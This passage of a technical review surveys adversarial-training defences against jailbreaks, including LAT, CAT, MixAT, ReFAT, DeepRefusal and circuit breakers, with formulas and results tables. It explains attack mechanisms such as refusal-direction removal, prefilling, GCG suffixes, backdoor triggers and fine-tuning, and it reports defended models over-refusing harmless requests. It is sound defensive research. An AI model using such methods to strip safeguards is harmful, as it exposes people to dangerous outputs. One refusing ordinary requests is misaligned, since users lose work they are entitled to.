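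They suggested a targeted adversary as the next step, and Sheshadri and colleagues built one. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $t$ and a refusal $t_{\text{refusal}}$. Write $P_\delta$ for the model's probabilities when the perturbation is present. The adversary minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(t \mid x) - \log\big(1-P_\delta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)\big)$$

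and the trainer minimises the same expression with the two answers swapped, which is HarmBench's pair of "toward" and "away" losses computed on a sabotaged model. Against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own limit on length. Several layers usually worked better than one, and they settled on four, spread roughly evenly through the network.

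They perturbed only the positions of the prompt, because the tokens after it differ between the two steps. The adversary fits $\delta$ with the harmful answer in place, but the model is trained to produce a refusal, so a perturbation fitted to the third word of the harmful answer has no counterpart in the refusal.

As in other refusal training, the full loss also includes a term on harmless conversations, computed without any perturbation. For Llama 2 this was ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. For Llama 3 it was a penalty on drifting from the original model, whose weights are $\theta^*$:

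$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The penalty generally worked better than fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning on answers worse than the model's own trains it to write worse answers, whereas the penalty only penalizes changes in its behavior.

### What a ball of activations can cover

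A ball of activations covers every jailbreak whose effect on the activations falls inside it, and there is reason to think that these include many that are in no dataset. Casper and colleagues argue that a model's later layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than the text does. Role-play, odd encodings and gibberish suffixes differ as text, but they may all work by weakening the signal that a request is harmful. If so, training the model to withstand a loss of that signal prepares it for all of them at once. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues examined worked roughly this way, by reducing activity along the refusal direction.

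This can fail because real prompts reach states outside the ball. In the example above, suppose that training at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ has raised the margin to 3.0. A reworded request that shifts the activation by 1.0 along $-w$ lowers the margin by 5, and the model complies, because training covered only shifts of up to 0.5. A more basic problem is that the perturbation changes the vectors at existing prompt positions, while a suffix adds new positions, so a prompt with a suffix isn't strictly a point in the ball. The training therefore protects against suffixes only if their effects are similar enough to those of the perturbations, and only experiments can show whether they are.

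The opposite failure is that the ball contains states no prompt can produce. Casper and colleagues point out that the mapping from one layer to the next doesn't usually reach every possible vector. They see this as an advantage, because a superset of the reachable states may include failures that nobody has found yet. But the model also has to defend itself against states that will never occur, which can make it worse at ordinary tasks. Enlarging the ball to deal with distant jailbreaks adds more unreachable states, so no radius fixes both problems.

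### Results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed both the latent activations and the input embeddings, and compared the result with refusal training on the same data. AutoPrompt in the table is an older gradient-guided search over tokens, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original model | Further refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations |
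|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

LAT reduced the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8%, but refusal training without any perturbation accounts for 84% of that reduction. The share is the same for GCG. The away term probably explains much of refusal training's effect, because it penalises harmful text at later positions too, which ordinary refusal training seldom does. The perturbations clearly add robustness to PAIR, where refusal training alone did not help, and they halve the remaining success rate of prefilling. However, LAT lowered the score on the MMLU knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it at 63.9%.

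The Llama 3 comparison has no model trained with embedding perturbations only, so we can't tell from it what the latent ones contribute, but the comparison on Llama 2 7B Chat includes such a model. Embedding perturbations alone cut the success rate of PAIR from 17.7% to 3.0%, prefilling from 27.7% to 4.3%, GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%, AutoPrompt from 8.2% to 0.7% and the many-shot attack from 20.8% to zero. Adding latent perturbations gave the best average robustness, but no success rate was above 4.3% before they were added. Adding them also lowered the score for conversational ability from 0.622 to 0.586.

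On Llama 2, the latent version also matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. It used about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, which is a better guide to a developer's costs. When Llama 3 was trained with an untargeted adversary instead of a targeted one, it was only slightly less robust to most attacks but much less robust to prefilling and GCG.

All these rates come from the StrongREJECT judge. Rates were higher under the HarmBench judge, though the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. For the embedding-trained Llama 2, PAIR's success rate was 17.7% under HarmBench, compared with about 3% under StrongREJECT, and prefilling's was 14.6% under HarmBench. Sheshadri and colleagues also found some working jailbreaks by hand.

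In *MixAT* (2025), another group re-tested the released Llama 3 LAT model on 40 HarmBench requests with seven attacks, counting plain requests as one. At least one attack worked on 90.0% of requests for the original Llama 3 and 40.0% for the LAT model. Against the LAT model, GCG failed every time, but PAIR succeeded on 20.0% of requests, persuasive paraphrases on 22.5% and jailbreaks written by people on 25.0%. The group could not reproduce the released model's robustness when it trained its own model with the public code, as at least one attack worked on 67.5% of requests.

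The re-test also found that the LAT model refused more harmless requests than the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues reported 99.8% compliance with harmless requests, and the released model likewise answered all 40 simple harmless questions in the re-test. But it answered only 63.6% of the requests in XSTest, down from 98.0% for the original model. XSTest consists of harmless requests that sound suspicious, so it can reveal what easy questions miss, that a model has started refusing requests because of their tone.

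### Backdoors and unlearning

Backdoors are a cleaner test of whether LAT covers attacks that no dataset lists, because the trainer doesn't know the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted a secret phrase that switched off harmlessness, and fine-tuned them using direct preference optimisation with and without latent perturbations. For one model, the harmlessness score with the trigger present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary training and to 2.7 with LAT. LAT succeeded on all five models and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point. Casper and colleagues had mixed results with an untargeted adversary, but their backdoors were of a different kind. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the trigger unlocked harmful behaviour in general, which the trainer had plenty of examples of.

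The unlearning experiments, which aim to make a model lose knowledge such as hazardous biology, bear more directly on whether training removes a capability. Zephyr 7B scored 62.5% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. An unlearning method based on gradient ascent reduced that to 37.4%, and the same method with LAT reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained each model repeatedly on the same two texts from the material it was supposed to have forgotten. The scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. On average across methods and subjects, this retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it.

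Two texts can't contain the answers to a biology exam, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights after LAT, though it was harder to recover. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results support, but don't yet confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour. The evidence on biology points more towards LAT blocking access to the knowledge more strongly.

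### Perturbing only the embeddings

The earliest place to perturb is the input embeddings, before any layer has acted. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether robustness there carries over to attacks made of real tokens. Their adversary may move the embedding of each token in the prompt by at most $\varepsilon$, and it takes ten steps of the form

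$$\delta^{k+1} = \delta^{k} + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta^{k})\big)$$

where $\hat y$ is the harmful answer and $\alpha$ is the step size. They solved the problem of scale by setting $\varepsilon$ to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding, depending on the model.

The main method of Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT (continuous adversarial training), combines toward and away losses with training on harmless chat. They tried HarmBench's form of the away loss, $-\log(1-p)$, but couldn't find a setting that kept the model both robust and useful. They minimised $\log p$ instead, with a cut-off to stop the optimiser from pushing the probability ever lower. Sheshadri and colleagues used the original form without this problem, which suggests that these methods depend heavily on tuning.

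A variant called CAPO needs no harmless data. It measures how much more the trained model favours the refusal $y$ over the harmful answer than the original model $\theta_0$ did, and steers that quantity to a fixed target:

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y \mid x)}, \qquad \ell_\beta(h) = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

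The constant $\beta$ sets the target. The loss penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short, so training does not keep pushing the model towards refusing everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that their training took 299 times less computation than R2D2's, and reported that robustness carried over to GCG, AutoDAN (which evolves readable jailbreaks) and PAIR. They also noted that earlier work had tested safety with the chat template, the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, but had run most tests of usefulness without it. With the template on, R2D2 often refused harmless requests. *MixAT* found the same in a re-test on versions of Zephyr 7B, where R2D2 answered only 30.0% of the 40 simple harmless questions and CAT answered 97.5%.

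The robustness carries over better to some attacks than to others. In the same re-test, CAT reduced the success rate of GCG on Llama 3 8B from 47.5% to 7.5%. PAIR's success rate rose from 67.5% to 70.0%, and that of a related attack that refines its rewordings in a tree search stayed at 47.5%. A 5% change to each word's vector is a plausible stand-in for a strange suffix, but not for a completely rewritten request. The coverage explanation predicts such failures when real prompts lie outside the ball.

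### Why continuous training might transfer to tokens

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer what they describe as the first theoretical account of this transfer. They study a much simpler model, a transformer layer with linear attention. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples of an unknown linear function, and it has to predict the function's value at a new point. An embedding matrix $W$ first transforms each input. During training, the adversary may shift the embedding of every example by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, it shifts the raw inputs of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$, in imitation of an adversarial suffix. For the trained model, the expected error under attack satisfies

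$$\mathcal{R} \;\le\; \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

The singular values $\sigma_i(W)$ are the factors by which $W$ stretches different directions. The bound falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, so training on perturbed embeddings limits the damage from perturbed inputs.

In this linear setting, the matrix $W$ turns an input shift of length $\rho$ into an embedding shift of length at most $\sigma_{\max}(W)\,\rho$. If $\varepsilon$ is at least that large, training has already covered every attack that shifts the input by $\rho$.

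It is less clear how much this explains about language models. The "suffix" in the theory alters existing examples rather than adding new ones, so the theory avoids the mismatch in positions. Fu and Wang also solve a simplified training problem, whose loss is an upper bound on the real one. The larger difficulty is that the bound, because of its $\mathcal{O}(1)$ term, doesn't distinguish useful robustness from a model that always predicts zero. Such a model is perfectly robust to perturbed examples because its output doesn't depend on them, and its constant error fits inside the $\mathcal{O}(1)$. According to their formula for the trained model, if $W$ stays fixed, the predictions do shrink towards zero as $\varepsilon$ grows. The equivalent in a chat model would be to refuse every request.

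Their experiments show that the concern arises in practice. CAT cut the success rate of PAIR on Llama 3.1 8B from 41.8% to 5.0%, a far better result than the re-test found on Llama 3. But a judge then preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model only 45.7% of the time, down from 86.0%. On Mistral 7B, CAT cut the success rate of GCG from 74.6% to 7.4%, and the preference rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%.

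The bound also suggests that the singular values of $W$ should be neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance. With the penalty, the preference rate for Vicuna 7B was 65.1%, compared with 36.7% under plain CAT, at similar or slightly lower robustness. For Llama 3.1 8B it was lower, at 29.7%. But they also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1 in the penalised version, which could preserve usefulness by itself. Varying the penalty's strength fivefold produced no clear trend. The experiments therefore only weakly support the role of singular values.

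### Mixing real prompts with perturbations

If rewritten requests lie outside the ball, one can move the ball to where they are. The method in *MixAT* has a language model rephrase each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and then searches for an embedding perturbation around the rephrased version. With $\mathcal{R}(x)$ for the set of rephrasings of $x$ and $\mathcal{B}(0,\varepsilon)$ for the ball, the adversary's options are

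$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{mixed}}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Half of the training batches use these, and the rest use perturbed plain requests. A simpler variant trains on rephrasings and on perturbed plain requests without combining the two. The table shows how often at least one of the seven attacks worked, and how many of the harmless XSTest requests each model answered.

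| Training | Llama 3 8B: at least one attack works | Llama 3 8B: harmless requests answered | Qwen2.5 14B: at least one attack works | Qwen2.5 14B: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's own | 90.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Embedding perturbations (CAT) | 82.5% | 48.4% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| Latent perturbations (public code) | 67.5% | 84.4% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
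| Rephrasings only | 70.0% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Both, kept separate | 37.5% | 32.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Perturbations around rephrasings | 25.0% | 40.0% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| The same, with some GCG suffixes | 15.0% | 47.6% | 5.0% | 46.8% |

Rephrasings and embedding perturbations each achieve little alone, but perturbing the embeddings of rephrased requests works well. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples helps further, but makes training take several times as long. These gains are what one would expect if jailbreaks succeed on inputs that training has not covered. Updating the attacks as the model trains also matters. When the team generated all the training attacks in advance on the original Llama 3, at least one test attack worked on 52.5% of requests instead of 25.0%.

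After mixed training, Llama 3 refuses 60% of harmless requests that merely sound suspicious, which is a severe drawback. Some of the lower attack success must come from these extra refusals, but they can't explain all of it, because CAT refuses nearly as often and is far easier to break. With only 40 test requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The attacks were also standard ones that nobody had adapted to this defence.

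Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, put the same diagnosis in statistical terms. Adversarial training reduces the worst-case loss around a fixed set of prompts, but a developer cares about the worst-case loss around all the prompts people might write. A better inner search doesn't close that gap. This would explain why models that resist optimised suffixes can still fail when someone rephrases a request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language.

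Hu and colleagues generate the missing prompts with a diffusion language model. Unlike an ordinary language model, it can fill in any part of a text given the rest, so they start with a harmful answer and sample requests that might have led to it. They draw 1,000 candidates for each harmful behaviour, keep the 16 that work best, and run CAT on the resulting 1,600 prompts. Prompts sampled this way for Llama 3 8B transferred much better than GCG suffixes to five other models, including the released LAT model. Hu and colleagues report that the trained models are substantially more robust than models trained with earlier methods.

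Hu and colleagues also prove that if the sampled prompts differ from real ones by at most $\gamma$ in total variation (a distance between distributions) and the loss never exceeds $M$, the sampled and true risks differ by at most $2M\gamma$. This bound is useful only if $\gamma$ is small, and $\gamma$ is hard to measure because nobody has the true distribution of harmful prompts. The logarithms in the training loss have no upper limit, so $M$ is an assumption. They also keep only the prompts that work best on the model they are about to train, so their samples reflect that model's current weaknesses more than the distribution the theorem describes.

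## Adversarial training against the refusal direction

Most of the computation in latent adversarial training goes to searching for a perturbation that makes the model misbehave. If most jailbreaks have the same effect on the activations, a trainer could skip the search and apply that effect directly. The obvious candidate is removing the refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues did this to Llama 3 8B, the model's refusal score on harmful requests fell from 0.95 to 0.01. Fine-tuning the model on harmful answers gave almost exactly the same score.

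*Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction during training and trains the model to refuse without it. DeepRefusal, introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is based on the same idea.

### Estimating and removing the direction

As before, the direction $r$ is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Removing it from an activation $h$ subtracts the component of $h$ along the unit vector $\hat r$, which gives $h' = h - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h$. ReFAT estimates a separate $r^{(l)}$ for each layer $l$ from activations at the last token of the prompt.

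Suppose activations have two dimensions, and harmful prompts average $(4, 4.5)$ and harmless ones $(1, 0.5)$. Then $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$. A harmful prompt at $(5, 5)$ has a component of $0.6\times5 + 0.8\times5 = 7$ along $\hat r$. Removing this component gives $(5,5) - 7\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, which has a component of zero along $\hat r$.

The average harmless prompt in the example has a component of 1, so zero is not necessarily a neutral value. Yu and colleagues found that the average component of harmless prompts in Llama 3 is also not zero, and that setting the component to zero degraded the model. When they use removal as an attack, they therefore set the component to the harmless average, which puts the prompt in the example at $(1.4, 0.2)$.

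Removing the refusal direction moves both averages to the same point, $(0.4, -0.3)$. A model that still refuses must be using something other than the difference between averages at that layer and position. It might, for instance, use information stored at other tokens or detect again in a later layer that the request is harmful.

### Evidence that jailbreaks share a mechanism

ReFAT depends on the claim that very different jailbreaks all weaken this one feature. Yu and colleagues ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks on 400 HarmBench requests, using Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They kept the attack prompts that worked and measured how each attack shifted the average activation. The shifts pointed largely along $-r$, and much less along the difference between two random groups of prompts.

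They then reset the component to its average value on plain harmful requests while the models processed the jailbreaks, and almost all the attacks stopped working. With the component held at that level, Llama 3's score for conversational ability fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, so the high value was not making the model refuse everything.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ran a better-controlled version of this test on one attack, FlipAttack, which scrambles word order. Against a Gemma 2 9B model with recovery training, the attack succeeded 82.0% of the time and reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0%.

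Yu and colleagues also claim that removing the direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but their evidence for this is weak. They compared the direction with 99 random vectors of the same length, and the versions of the direction from the last few layers did nearly as much damage as the most damaging random vector. Random vectors do very little damage in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this comparison doesn't show how the direction compares with what a gradient search would find.

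### How ReFAT trains

Each model trains for one pass over 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless requests that sound suspicious:

1. Every four steps, compute $r^{(l)}$ afresh for each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts.
2. With probability 0.5, remove it from the activations of the harmful prompts in the batch, in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers.
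3. Update the weights so that the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones.

If $H$ stands for the activations, $R$ for the directions at all layers and $p$ for the probability of removal, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[p\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H - R) + (1-p)\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big]$$

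where $y$ is the refusal or the helpful answer. The direction needs updating because the weights change. Otherwise the model could rotate its refusal signal slightly, and the removal would no longer touch it.

The formula subtracts the whole vector $r$, but the accompanying text describes removing the direction, which is a different operation. In the example, subtraction takes $(5, 5)$ to $(2, 1)$, which still has a component of 2 along $\hat r$. Coalson and Hong note that ReFAT has no official implementation, so it is hard to check which version produced the results.

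ReFAT needs much less computation than R2D2, CAT or LAT. It runs 64 extra prompts every four steps, which adds half a batch per step, so each update takes 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass. CAT and LAT each take 11 forward and 11 backward passes, and R2D2 takes 2,566 forward and six backward. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT needs 1,700 times fewer total passes than R2D2, but that ratio is correct only for forward passes. Counting both kinds, ReFAT needs about 1,030 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about nine times fewer than CAT or LAT.

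The success rates below are averages over three automatic judges. The LAT column shows results for the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, while the other defences were trained on the same requests as ReFAT.

| Attack on Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal training | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10.4% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| GCG suffix | 27.1% | 28.3% | 11.8% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
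| PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 7.1% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 53.3% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 45.0% | 10.4% |

ReFAT defends much better than CAT and LAT against the attack it trained on, better against PAIR, and slightly worse against GCG. It did not make the model more reluctant to answer, as compliance on XSTest was 97.6%, against 97.2% before training. On Mistral 7B, it cut the success rate of PAIR from 69.7% to 21.8% and that of AutoDAN from 77.4% to 28.5%, though both attacks still succeed fairly often.

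Some of the GCG suffixes that still worked made the model answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to the prompts used to estimate the refusal direction, which are ordinary English instructions. This is another coverage gap, in the data that define the perturbation.

The evaluation included only one attack aimed at the defence itself, which was to remove the refusal direction, and this is nearly the same perturbation that training used. The other attacks came from HarmBench and used default settings, though they were run directly against the trained models. The evaluation did not include prefilling, embedding-space attacks or a direction optimised against the finished model.

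### DeepRefusal

DeepRefusal differs from ReFAT in three ways. Xie and colleagues choose a single direction before training, using Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure, and never update it. They remove this direction at random places, including at answer tokens. They also add examples in which 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer precede the refusal, much like the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues.

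For each layer, the method draws $Q_l$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It draws $M_{l,t}$ in the same way for each token position $t$ and applies

$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top} h_t^{(l)}$$

The method removes the refusal direction from a given activation only when both random draws are 1. This happens with probability $p^2$, or a quarter of the time at the chosen setting of $p = 0.5$. Training takes about 45 minutes on one GPU.

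On Llama 3 8B, the success rate of removing the refusal direction fell from 92.5% to 0.2%, and the success rate of prefilling fell from 86.8% to 0.4%. The success rate of CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, fell from 87.1% to 0.2%, although the training data contained nothing like it. The training was less effective on other models. Removing the direction still worked on 36.9% of requests for Llama 2 7B, and CodeAttack still worked on 73.5% for Mistral 7B.

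Xie and colleagues varied $p$ on Llama 3 8B. The second column is the square of the first.

| $p$ | Activations altered | GCG succeeds | CodeAttack succeeds | Removing the direction succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50.0% | 46.7% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 34.0% | 14.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 22.0% | 0.8% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
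| 0.7 | 49% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Raising $p$ to 0.5 achieves nearly all the robustness, and raising it further mostly makes the model refuse more harmless requests. At $p = 1$ the model never trains with the direction intact, so it has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound suspicious without the feature that separates them best. That may be why it refuses half of the harmless ones. The test prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench, which also supplied 500 different training prompts, so over-refusal could be worse on prompts from other sources. Coalson and Hong found that their DeepRefusal version of Gemma 2 2B answered only 34% of 50 harmless XSTest requests, compared with 98% for the original model.

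Each part of the training defends against a different kind of attack. Without the harmful prefixes, prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time and GCG 50.0%, but removing the refusal direction never worked. Using a separate direction for each layer, instead of one for all layers, brought removal's success rate back up to 77.4%.

When Xie and colleagues recomputed the directions during training, as in ReFAT, attacks that removed the refusal direction succeeded 75.8% of the time, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported 10.4% for ReFAT on the same model. Xie and colleagues say that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. Prefilling also succeeded 76.2% of the time on this variant, so the training may have failed for a more general reason than the choice of direction.

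Coalson and Hong also could not reliably reproduce ReFAT's results, so they left it out of their comparison. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained it on eight models. They scored each defence on harm under five attacks and multiplied that score by measures of answer quality and retained knowledge. ReFAT scored below the undefended model on five of the eight. On Qwen2.5 7B, average harm under prefilling was 0.53 with ReFAT and 0.10 with no defence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Brugere and colleagues were promoting a competing method and did not tune ReFAT for each model. Still, three groups have now failed to match ReFAT's published robustness, so its results deserve less confidence than the table above suggests.

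### Refusal along other directions

Training against one direction works only if the model can't rely for refusal on another direction that an attacker could remove just as easily. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found refusal cones, described in the discussion of shallow refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed directions for different kinds of refusal, and their pairwise cosine similarities are typically only 0.4 to 0.6.

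Xie and colleagues tested three other ways of constructing the direction, two of them based on these cones. None succeeded more than 1.3% of the time against DeepRefusal on Llama 3 8B, the only model they used for this test. They say which model the direction came from in their main tests but not in these three, which matters because a direction found on the original model would be a much weaker attack than one found on the defended model.

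Coalson and Hong ran an independent test with two directions, one from the difference of means and one from a gradient search. The gradient search looks for a vector that causes refusals when added and stops them when removed.

| Model with DeepRefusal | Difference-of-means direction removed | Gradient-optimised direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0% | 37.5% |
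| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.0% | 6.5% |

On two of the four models, the better search found a direction that training had not protected. DeepRefusal still helps a great deal, since removing the optimised direction from the original Llama 3 succeeded 93.0% of the time. Coalson and Hong also ran PAIR, which Xie and colleagues had not, and it succeeded on 4.5% to 26.0% of requests across five models. Xie and colleagues did not test embedding-space attacks or combine removal with prefilling, and they explicitly excluded fine-tuning.

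Coalson and Hong's own method trains against a growing list of directions. In each of ten rounds, a gradient search finds a direction whose removal stops refusals, and the trainer adds it to the list. The model then learns to refuse with everything on the list removed:

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

The columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ directions found so far. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from the finished Llama 3 model, it gave harmful answers to 1% of requests. In a comparison run, each round removed only the newest direction, and removing all ten then raised the rate from 0% to 97%. A model trained against one direction at a time can evidently return to relying on earlier ones, which is a problem for any method that recomputes a single direction and discards the previous one.

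Even after training with the longer list, a new gradient search on the Llama 3 model found a direction whose removal bypassed refusal on 17.0% of requests. Prefilling, which this method does not train against, succeeded 83.5 to 87.5% of the time on the same model. The model's refusal depended less on any single direction than before, but it still depended heavily on the first few tokens of the response.

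Refusal may be narrow partly because of the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a case study of one small model, OLMo 2 1B, traced the refusal direction to the loss on the first token of refusals. When nearly all refusals start alike, the weight updates concentrate in a few dimensions. More varied openings can spread the updates out and make refusal harder to remove. If this holds for larger models, the remedy would take much less compute than adversarial training.

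ReFAT does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on harmful data for 100 steps, and average harm reached 0.73 for the undefended model and 0.77 for the one with ReFAT. All seven defences they tried, including their own, ended within 0.07 of the undefended model. However ReFAT had changed the refusal mechanism, it left the ability to give harmful answers easy to recover.

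## Representation rerouting, the method behind circuit breakers

Representation rerouting (RR) trains a model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. Latent adversarial training and ReFAT instead teach a model to refuse while an adversary interferes with its activations. RR uses no adversary, and its main loss does not involve refusal.

### The case for training on outputs

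Zou and colleagues start from the idea that harmful outputs are easier to cover in training than the prompts that elicit them. Nobody can list every prompt that might get a model to explain how to build a bomb, because the list would have to include disguises, translations and gibberish suffixes that nobody has thought of yet. The explanations vary much less, and a developer can collect examples of them. If training could change the internal states that produce such text, the developer would have to cover only the harmful outputs, not every possible attack.

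They also point out that an attack on a language model has to work for longer than an attack on an image classifier. The classifier makes one decision, but a harmful answer takes many tokens, and the defence has a chance to interrupt at each one.

Zou and colleagues say they aim to remove a hazard, the model's ability to produce harmful output. In their terms, adversarial training removes particular vulnerabilities and input filters reduce exposure to attacks, but the hazard remains. Because they claim removal in the sense used earlier, RR has to meet a higher standard than a method meant only to make refusals more reliable.

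For RR to work, harmful answers must have enough in common internally, whatever attack elicits them, that training on some of them changes the others too. Zou and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the representation behind a harmful output is independent of any attack that can elicit it. That can't be literally true, because a transformer computes the activations at each output token from all the earlier tokens, including the attack.

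### RMU, the method it came from

RR grew out of work on making models forget. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method for lowering models' scores on the biology and cybersecurity questions.

RMU draws a random vector $u$ of length one and keeps it fixed throughout training. Let $a$ be the original model's activation for a token and $a'$ the activation of the model in training. The method minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

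$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \lVert a' - c\,u\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert a' - a\rVert_2^2$$

The forget loss pulls the activations on hazardous text, such as virology papers, towards a long vector unrelated to the subject. The constant $c$ sets the vector's length. Li and colleagues found that lengthening the activations in an early layer makes it hard for later layers to process them. The retain loss keeps the activations on Wikipedia text close to their original values. The team computed both losses at a single layer and updated only that layer and the two before it.

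On Zephyr 7B, RMU lowered the score on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The general knowledge score fell by only one percentage point, but the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues then ran GCG on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. GCG jailbroke the original Yi 34B model within 50 steps, while the version with RMU was still producing gibberish after 2,500.

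Linear classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations could barely identify the right answers, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. But they conceded that RMU, which changes three layers, may obfuscate knowledge more than it removes it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* draws the conclusion in its title from a later analysis of the Zephyr model. RR builds on RMU's idea, so the same doubt applies to it.

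### Choosing the training data

RR replaces the hazardous papers with Zou and colleagues' "circuit breaker set", a collection of short harmful requests and harmful answers. An uncensored language model wrote both. Zou and colleagues discarded any example whose wording overlapped too much with the behaviours in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to test on. This filter removes near-copies but doesn't keep whole topics out of the training data.

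Good refusal training complicates rerouting. When Llama 3 reads a harmful request, its activations are those of a model about to refuse, so rerouting them could damage the refusal and leave the harmful states unchanged. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the harmful requests from the training examples and kept the answers. The model then processes harmful text, much as it does under a prefilling attack, without first reading a request it would refuse.

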